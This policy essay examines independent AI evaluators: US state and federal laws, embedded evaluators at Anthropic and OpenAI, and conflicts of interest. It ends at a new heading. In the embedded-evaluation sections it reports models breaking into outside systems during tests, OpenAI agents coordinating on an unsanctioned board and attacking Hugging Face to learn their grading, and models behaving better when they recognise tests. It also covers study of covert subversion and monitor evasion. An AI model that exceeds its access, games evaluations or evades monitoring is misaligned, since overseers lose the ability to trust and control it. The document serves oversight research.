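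Companies may see little reason to pay for a voluntary audit that gives them such weak legal protection. CBIA, Connecticut's main business association, made this complaint about the state's scheme in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*. The Senate committee answered that the trust of customers and government buyers might be incentive enough. Nobody has tested this for IVOs, but companies already pay for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which don't shield them from lawsuits. Weak legal protection also does less damage when the evaluator is wrong.

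### What the four states enacted

California's final law does much less than its supporters had hoped. As of July 2026, the bill would still have created a commission to write two levels of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a stricter one for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the standards. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the removal but called a state framework for independent verification organisations premature.

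The final text of *SB 813*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could test the same hiring tool differently and both keep their designation. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

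Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence. The report need not include the IVO's audit findings, so legislators might not learn how many AI systems had failed.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 auditors must join a state registry before offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred the auditor from taking such a job for 12 months after the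 audit.

These rules would have helped in New York, where some employers used their own staff as bias auditors. But registration is weaker evidence of competence than designation as an IVO, because applicants for designation must show their qualifications.

Sources disagree about which Connecticut law contains the state's pilot. Kalkar and colleagues and Fathom place it in House Bill 5222, but an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) places it in section 33 of Senate Bill 5, which became Public Act 26-15, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The assurance firm BABL AI also describes the pilot as part of that act. HB 5222 became a separate law, Public Act 26-100, and its official title, as given by FastDemocracy (2026), concerns matters such as plumbing, funeral contracts and donation bins. The evidence therefore favours Senate Bill 5, although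 HB 5222 may contain a related provision.

Connecticut's pilot begins in July 2027. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organisations, and companies can volunteer to have their AI systems verified against risk standards set by the state. An earlier version of the bill would have protected participants from some claims under state consumer and privacy law (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Under the enacted version, a company can use its verification as evidence when a private person sues it for an injury, but not when the state takes enforcement action. A policy research institute will evaluate the pilot, so Connecticut could learn whether verification works before deciding whether to require it. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association objects to the pilot partly because it might lead to mandatory verification.

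Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a summary.

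This is mainly an audit of compliance. The auditor does not have to repeat the developer's tests, such as those for whether a model can help with biological weapons. To the extent that developers are judged against their own frameworks, they can make the audit easier by promising less. Illinois also requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" but does not name a body to check that they are.

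Virginia's HB 797, from April 2026, only asks the state's Technology and Science Commission to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful.

| | California | Connecticut | Illinois | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes evaluation | Any company that chooses to | Companies that join the pilot | Large developers of the most advanced models | Nobody yet |
| Who designates evaluators | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection | Nobody | Subject of the study |
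| Is evaluation compulsory? | No | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No |
| Which risks count | Risks of AI systems and models in general | Risks in standards set by the state | Catastrophic risks | Not applicable |
| Legal benefit | Relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm | Evidence in private injury suits | No separate benefit, since the audit is a duty | None |

### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, was the first federal proposal that year to include IVOs. It would require large developers to hire an IVO twice a year. CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, would license the IVOs, review their reports and refer serious matters to the Attorney General. It could suspend or revoke a licence. People could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct, which might attract more firms to the work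 but would remove one reason to do it carefully.

The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come about in certain ways, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon or evading human control. An IVO would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate to ensure that the model's expected benefits outweighed this risk.

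One way to apply that test is to compare expected values. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. At a 1% chance of disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3% the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. No current evaluation can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so the result would depend on the evaluator's judgement. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers, not IVOs, decide which risks justify intervention.

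In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, listed as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). It would have required large developers to be assessed every six months by independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed through the Department of Commerce. Fathom (2026) called it the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, considered it a useful step but wanted evaluators to be more independent and companies to keep records as events happen. Without such records, an evaluator who arrives months later has to rely on the company's reconstruction of why it released a model.

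By December 2026, Congress had three main proposals before it, including a revised FRONTIER Act. The AI publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator within the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how they would use these powers:

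- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the reverse of SB 813's original offer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

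Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which leaked in October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Kalkar and colleagues, that risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

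That is a narrower trigger than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in June. In an essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Amodei compared advanced models to airliners and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail high safety standards. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of its bill that would override some state laws.

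The choice between these proposals matters most when an evaluation is inconclusive. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer that could not satisfy the regulator would have to wait. Under Anthropic's bill, the model would stay on the market unless the government could prove an imminent danger. Inconclusive evaluations may be common. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to design evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends, and how little agreement there is about the main risks.

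Both rules have drawbacks. Waiting for approval delays useful models, and a cautious regulator may never feel certain enough to grant it. If the government must instead prove imminent danger, it needs its strongest evidence when outsiders know least about the model.

### Competition to be lenient

The California Senate committee warned that IVOs competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. A developer could choose the least demanding evaluator. Under the bill as it then stood, the worst penalty an IVO faced was losing its designation, and each IVO would have audited its own independence from the industry.

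Competition between evaluators may be weaker than this suggests. Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify. Developers would then have less choice, but a government might hesitate to remove an evaluator if the others could not take over its work. Fathom also had an interest in the bill passing because it hoped to become an evaluator.

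California's final law addresses part of the objection. The agency must consider how an IVO handles conflicts of interest, and it can act against one that misrepresents its work or neglects its records. But even an IVO whose fee never depends on the result may still want to please a client so that it returns the next year. The risk is greater in Illinois, where developers choose their own auditors without agency approval. Stronger remedies would separate payment from selection, for example through a pooled fund.

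### What a finding should trigger

*The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay Leicht wrote around the time OpenAI released its o1 model, argued that an accurate evaluation that changes nothing also weakens later ones. If testers publish alarming results and the developer releases the model anyway, without visible harm, opponents of regulation can cite that release the next time testers raise an alarm. Leicht proposed that evaluators, or a neutral body that combines their results, attach a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits. The recommendation would also distinguish a danger in the current model from a warning about later ones.

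When Leicht wrote, no jurisdiction required a model to achieve particular results before release. The EU can now restrict a dangerous model, but the state laws mostly leave others to decide how to respond to an IVO's findings. An unfavourable finding has no automatic consequence in California, and in Illinois it goes to the Attorney General, who decides whether to act.

A finding can still be useful without an automatic penalty, because a buyer may reject the product or an injured person may use the report in court. But they can do so only if they can see the result, which companies often prefer to keep private.

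Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure that lies between publication alone and an immediate ban:

1. The IVO records its question, methods and information needs before it begins testing.
2. If the company refuses to provide information, an independent arbitrator makes a binding decision.
3. The company and the body that oversees IVOs receive the full report.
4. The company corrects the faults or disputes them. The IVO retests any corrections, and a separate panel of IVOs reviews technical disputes.
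5. The IVO publishes the overall result, its evaluation boundary and its limits. If the case needs corrective action, the relevant regulator or court receives the full report.

An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not gain a favourable finding by withholding information. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which depended on an outside developer for data about its algorithm. When state auditors asked for the data, the agency could not supply credible, complete and timely records. A finding of "insufficient evidence" would have alerted the public to the inadequate records, but legislators would still have to specify in law whether the agency could keep using the algorithm.

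### Which risks need an IVO

Illinois's law and the June and July federal proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks from a few developers, so they would not cover a tool that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants. Yet in a survey cited in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Kalkar and colleagues argue that public investment in IVOs could therefore produce a profession that answers developers' questions well but serves the organisations deploying AI badly.

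The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights non-profit, also warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public. It gives New York City's hiring law as an example of a law too narrow to change much of what employers do.

There is a reasonable case for starting with catastrophic risks, because they could affect people who never chose to use the product and an ordinary employer has no means of testing for them. That supports making evaluations of these risks compulsory first, but it doesn't justify definitions that exclude all other risks. California and Connecticut show that a state can leave the range of risks open, although neither has yet tested whether one system can cover them all.

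Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) surveyed views on when IVOs are useful and what makes their work credible. According to Kalkar and colleagues, respondents found IVOs useful mainly for high-risk applications, where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was insufficient. For catching real harms, they rated IVOs combined with other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone. They considered technical expertise the most important condition for credible verification.

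Kalkar and colleagues do not report alongside these results how many people responded or how they were chosen, so the survey is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. It also measured opinions about IVOs, not how well IVOs perform. Still, a law that followed its main result would cover some hiring tools, which Illinois's law leaves out.

### Too few evaluators

Business groups in California called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards and staff. These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but supporters of IVOs also describe a shortage. According to Kalkar and colleagues, qualified evaluators are few and overlap heavily with the staff of leading AI companies. Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom they cite, describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, who often share ideas about which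 risks matter. An evaluator with no financial conflict of interest could therefore still overlook the same danger as the developer.

The Assembly committee saw the shortage that the business groups complained about as a reason for California to set rules on who may audit and what standards they must follow. Several earlier California bills had included compulsory audits, among them one that became a 2025 law on advanced models, but none of those requirements had survived by July 2026. Creating the profession before requiring audits was a way out of that deadlock, though people may be slow to train as auditors while no company has to hire them.

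Illinois may not need many auditors, because few companies train the most advanced models and earn more than $500 million a year. The shortage of auditors would be much more serious if states extended compulsory evaluation to deployers, as critics of the narrow focus on large developers would like. Evaluators of deployers would need to understand the workplace as well as the model, and would sometimes need to include people from affected groups, such as disabled users when testing accessibility.

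## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators have access close to an employee's, and can follow a model through its training, read internal records and question the staff. Illinois will require only a yearly audit of large developers, and no law requires the two companies to allow embedded evaluators, so they can end the arrangement.

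### From pledges to contracts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first pledge in an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). He committed the company to giving a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

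The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This promise is weaker than Altman's or Amodei's, because a company can work with an auditor without letting it see what employees see.

Anthropic had already chosen its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also an important commercial partner: in December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the firm and plans to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude.

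The arrangement with METR, a non-profit, followed on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, and relies on individuals, charities and government bodies.

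METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal is justified, as Сизов (2026) explains in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

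OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Their first assessments cover models during training and internal use. The table compares the arrangements with the clearest scope.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Access comparable to an employee's |
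| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly the tools that Anthropic's risk assessors have |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records |
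| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Goodfire's own analysis software, with its researchers embedded at OpenAI |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each assessor "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what the assessment needs. Apollo has a team of six for four months. METR can set its own priorities, but its first assessment covers only one training run. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but it does not mention Altman's stronger pledge. It calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still widen access.

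Goodfire's role is the least like independent evaluation. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less to rely on than a report written for them.

Anthropic has come closer to meeting its pledge on access, but METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom authorities place inside banks, and Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

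### What tests of finished models miss

A developer's staff often use a new model before any customer does, and they may connect it to the company's own code and computers. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from that use. METR made this argument in its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

Tests of a finished model also show only how it behaves during the test. A model that recognises the test may behave better than usual, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limits of the company's own assessment. An evaluator inside the company can compare the test results with records of the model's behaviour in normal use.

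Anthropic experienced the first problem directly. During cybersecurity tests, its models were told that they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup connected them to the internet and they broke into outside systems. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so testing the final version could not have prevented it.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across this set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

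The benefit in this case came before METR had detected anything, because Anthropic had to prepare its records for an outsider. Some of New York's employers similarly began to document their hiring software once they faced an audit. The case also shows a weakness in relying on the company to select the material, since an evaluator who had received only the original 141,000 transcripts would have missed the fourth incident too.

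The larger search also shows how much evaluators depend on automated tools. A first scan reduced the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Six people each reading 200 transcripts a day would need 21 years to read those 9.2 million. An embedded team can check samples and design its own searches, but it cannot read everything, and the company's own model may have the same blind spots as the model under investigation.

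### What outsiders learned from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Its staff consulted thousands of logs and used laptops that the company supplied.

METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

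Hugging Face could look for traces of the break-in on its own computers, but evidence about the agents' motives lay mostly in OpenAI's records. The motive matters for deciding what to fix. If agents want the answers, a developer can protect them better, but agents that want to know how they will be graded may attack any system they think holds that information. METR's conclusion about motive is less certain than its count of agents, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced its actions.

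The investigation came after the harm, but evaluators with permanent access might notice an unauthorised message board while agents are still using it, if someone is looking for one. In July, before any of the autumn's agreements, METR had set out the questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer and the access it might need.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI shows what evaluators can do with access before anything goes wrong. It concerns subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. Apollo will examine four claims:

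1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Demanding tests and simulated attacks do not provoke it.
3. The model has not attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model did attempt it, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable.

An outsider with ordinary access to a finished model could test only the second claim well. Testing the first requires training data and records of how the developer changed the training, and testing the third requires records of internal use.

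The fourth claim determines how much weight the second and third deserve. Suppose a model attempts subversion five times and monitoring has an independent 50% chance of detecting each attempt. Monitoring would miss all five about 3% of the time (0.5^5), so a clean record is fairly reassuring. With a 10% chance of detection, it would miss all five 59% of the time, and a clean record would mean little. Real attempts may not be independent, because a model that knows how to avoid a monitor once can do it again.

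Two exercises give reason to doubt that detection is close to certain. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 also found some. Both companies could then fix the vulnerabilities, whether or not anyone published the details.

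Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

The terms are more restrictive about what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish this information only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumour, but if an employee tells Apollo about a problem that left no record, the public might never learn what it was.

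### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on its own risks show how an outside evaluator's findings change with access. The first of three recent reviews, from May 2026, examined Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

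The October review covered misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The relevant part of Anthropic's report makes eight main claims, including that models probably do not have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

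The review appeared five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, but it was done under the older terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

Their best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their conclusion is therefore a poor guide to the risk from later models, which may be more capable.

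The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could at least tell readers this without revealing the examples.

METR's embedded access led to two more publications on 5 November. The larger one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. In the other, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

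Outside evaluation should bring this kind of disagreement to light. A threshold is supposed to make a company act before a danger becomes serious, and a company under pressure to release models has a reason to interpret its own threshold generously. But outsiders will struggle to settle who is right, because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the main assessment. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

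METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the omitted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. This ambiguity makes METR's summary harder to rely on, because readers who cannot see the evidence cannot tell how much of the conclusion is METR's judgement.

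### Operating conditions and assurance levels

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation and research organisations, published an open letter on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators must keep editorial control, and must not belong to an AI company, have other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on their findings.
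- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies must not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and evaluators need funding that would survive such conclusions.
- Access should equal that of the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments inside the company.

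Several signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, all of which have since become embedded evaluators. These signatories know what evaluators need, but their organisations gain work and influence if companies follow the advice.

Accenture would fail the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic. METR's arrangement at Anthropic meets most of the fifth, but OpenAI's narrower access does not. The third is harder to apply because the signatories would let companies remove information to protect critical interests in intellectual property, and Anthropic could argue that everything it had METR remove qualifies. A company could therefore comply with the condition as written and still withhold most of the key evidence.

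The forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It includes a checklist covering areas such as control, employment and financial interests. For example, the evaluated company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. No outside body enforces the standard, so readers depend on evaluators to complete the checklist accurately.

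In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels for audits of leading AI developers. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. These levels describe how confident readers can be in an audit's result, whereas AEF-1 mostly concerns the terms on which an evaluator works.

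A completely independent evaluator may see too little to be confident of anything. The October review of Anthropic's report belongs near the bottom of Brundage's scale because the reviewers relied on a document that Anthropic wrote. METR's embedded team can do better, but neither company's arrangement comes near the top level, which would require evaluators to verify that nobody had hidden records from them.

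### Ties to the industry

The most detailed criticism of the evaluators' independence is Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), which traces the careers and funding of people in the forum's member organisations. Many previously worked for AI companies or for charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that gives heavily to AI safety. Some donors to those charities have also invested in AI companies. Bak-Coleman compares this to an oil company's investors funding the organisations that check its environmental record.

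Bak-Coleman's argument is about whether the public can reasonably trust the evaluators. He applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. The map of connections does not show that any finding was biased, and he does not claim that it does.

Gyges, who writes an AI newsletter, had already answered that question against METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses money from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people can check a company with thousands of employees.

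Some of this criticism predates the terms METR obtained in October. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic gave up its veto and agreed to let METR comment on removals, which makes it harder for the company to suppress a finding unnoticed. METR also announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could hire more people and survive losing access to one company. However, the new terms don't address the social ties, and METR can't quickly gain experienced evaluators even with more money.

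People involved in the forum answered Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1. After reading the standard, he published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which identifies several gaps in it. The employment question covers only evaluators who work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, not people who recently left or are discussing a job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about interests from the previous four years.

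This gap affected METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the checklist's employment question was still "No". To its credit, METR disclosed the talks itself, which suggests that its own practice is stricter than the checklist. But disclosure only tells readers that the evaluator had an incentive to favour Anthropic; it doesn't remove the incentive. California's registry rules will go further and forbid such talks during an audit.

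Another gap concerns evaluators with ties to a competitor of the company they assess. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not by itself rule out the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Even so, independence from the evaluated company is not enough, because an evaluator can have a reason to be harsh if a competitor has invested in it.

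Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop evaluators from worrying about future access. This may be the hardest problem, because a non-profit that takes no fee still needs the company's permission to continue. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it has resisted this pressure so far, but they cannot show what it would do with a finding serious enough to threaten a product release or Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

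Anthropic agrees with part of the criticism. It pays Accenture directly, but wrote in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither yet exists (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Such funding would take Accenture's fee out of Anthropic's control, but the two companies would still do other business together. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an unfavourable finding could damage a product that Accenture relies on.

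### Access and evidence

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest might not produce useful results, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. METR's reviews support the title's distinction between access and evidence. Access helped METR judge the monitoring and the early-warning threshold, but its reviewers still lacked a method for confidently ruling out misalignment.

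Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them.

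Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence so that researchers can develop standards without relying on private judgement. Anthropic objects that some information would help malicious users or competitors. Both concerns are reasonable. Details that would speed up a competitor's training may need to stay private, but companies could often publish a survey's questions, the number of answers and a monitoring system's error rate without revealing those details. METR found a miscounted survey response in May because it could examine how Anthropic had reached its figures.

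Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, also argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face may itself become an evaluator at Anthropic. Repeatability is a good test of whether access has produced reliable evidence. If Apollo and METR separately examined the same training run and reached the same conclusion, outsiders would have more reason to trust it than if only one had.

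METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. It was a pilot, but having one evaluator cover all four companies in one exercise was a step towards comparing them. The autumn's arrangements give deeper access, but the questions and terms differ at each company, which makes the results harder to compare.

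### What regulators and deployers can use

Regulators gain the most from embedded evaluation, because without it they would often have to rely on a company's own account of its unreleased models. They can see from METR's disagreement about the early-warning threshold where that account may be too favourable, and an authority with legal powers can demand the evidence that METR's table lists as undisclosed. The European Commission has such powers and could use METR's published work to decide where to look first. It would still have to repeat the important checks, because METR's findings have no legal force and part of their basis is secret.

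Deployers gain much less from these evaluations. An employer that uses Claude to rank job applicants learns nothing about fairness from an assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is moving. A company that lets AI agents operate its computers has more reason to read the reports, because an agent that ignores its limits inside Anthropic might also do so elsewhere. But that company's agents have different tools, instructions and monitoring, which the evaluation doesn't cover.

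Accenture could help fill this gap. Anthropic chose it partly because it knows how businesses use AI, and it could bring the problems it sees among its clients into the tests at Anthropic. It may be the best-informed embedded evaluator for deployers, but its commercial ties also give them the most reason to want a second opinion.

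## Who pays and who chooses the evaluator: an experiment in India and proposals for AI

Anthropic chose and pays Accenture, while METR refuses money from the companies it examines. Nobody has measured how much such differences affect findings about AI, but there is good evidence from factory pollution audits, which face a similar problem. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which some factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors.

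### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain factories that could pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Under the original system, the factory hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, take air and water samples, and report the results to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

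Yet the audits were suspiciously cheap. Factories that reported a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

Together with the regulator, the researchers studied all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

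1. The researchers chose an auditor for each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the sampling and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

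### The effect on reports and on pollution

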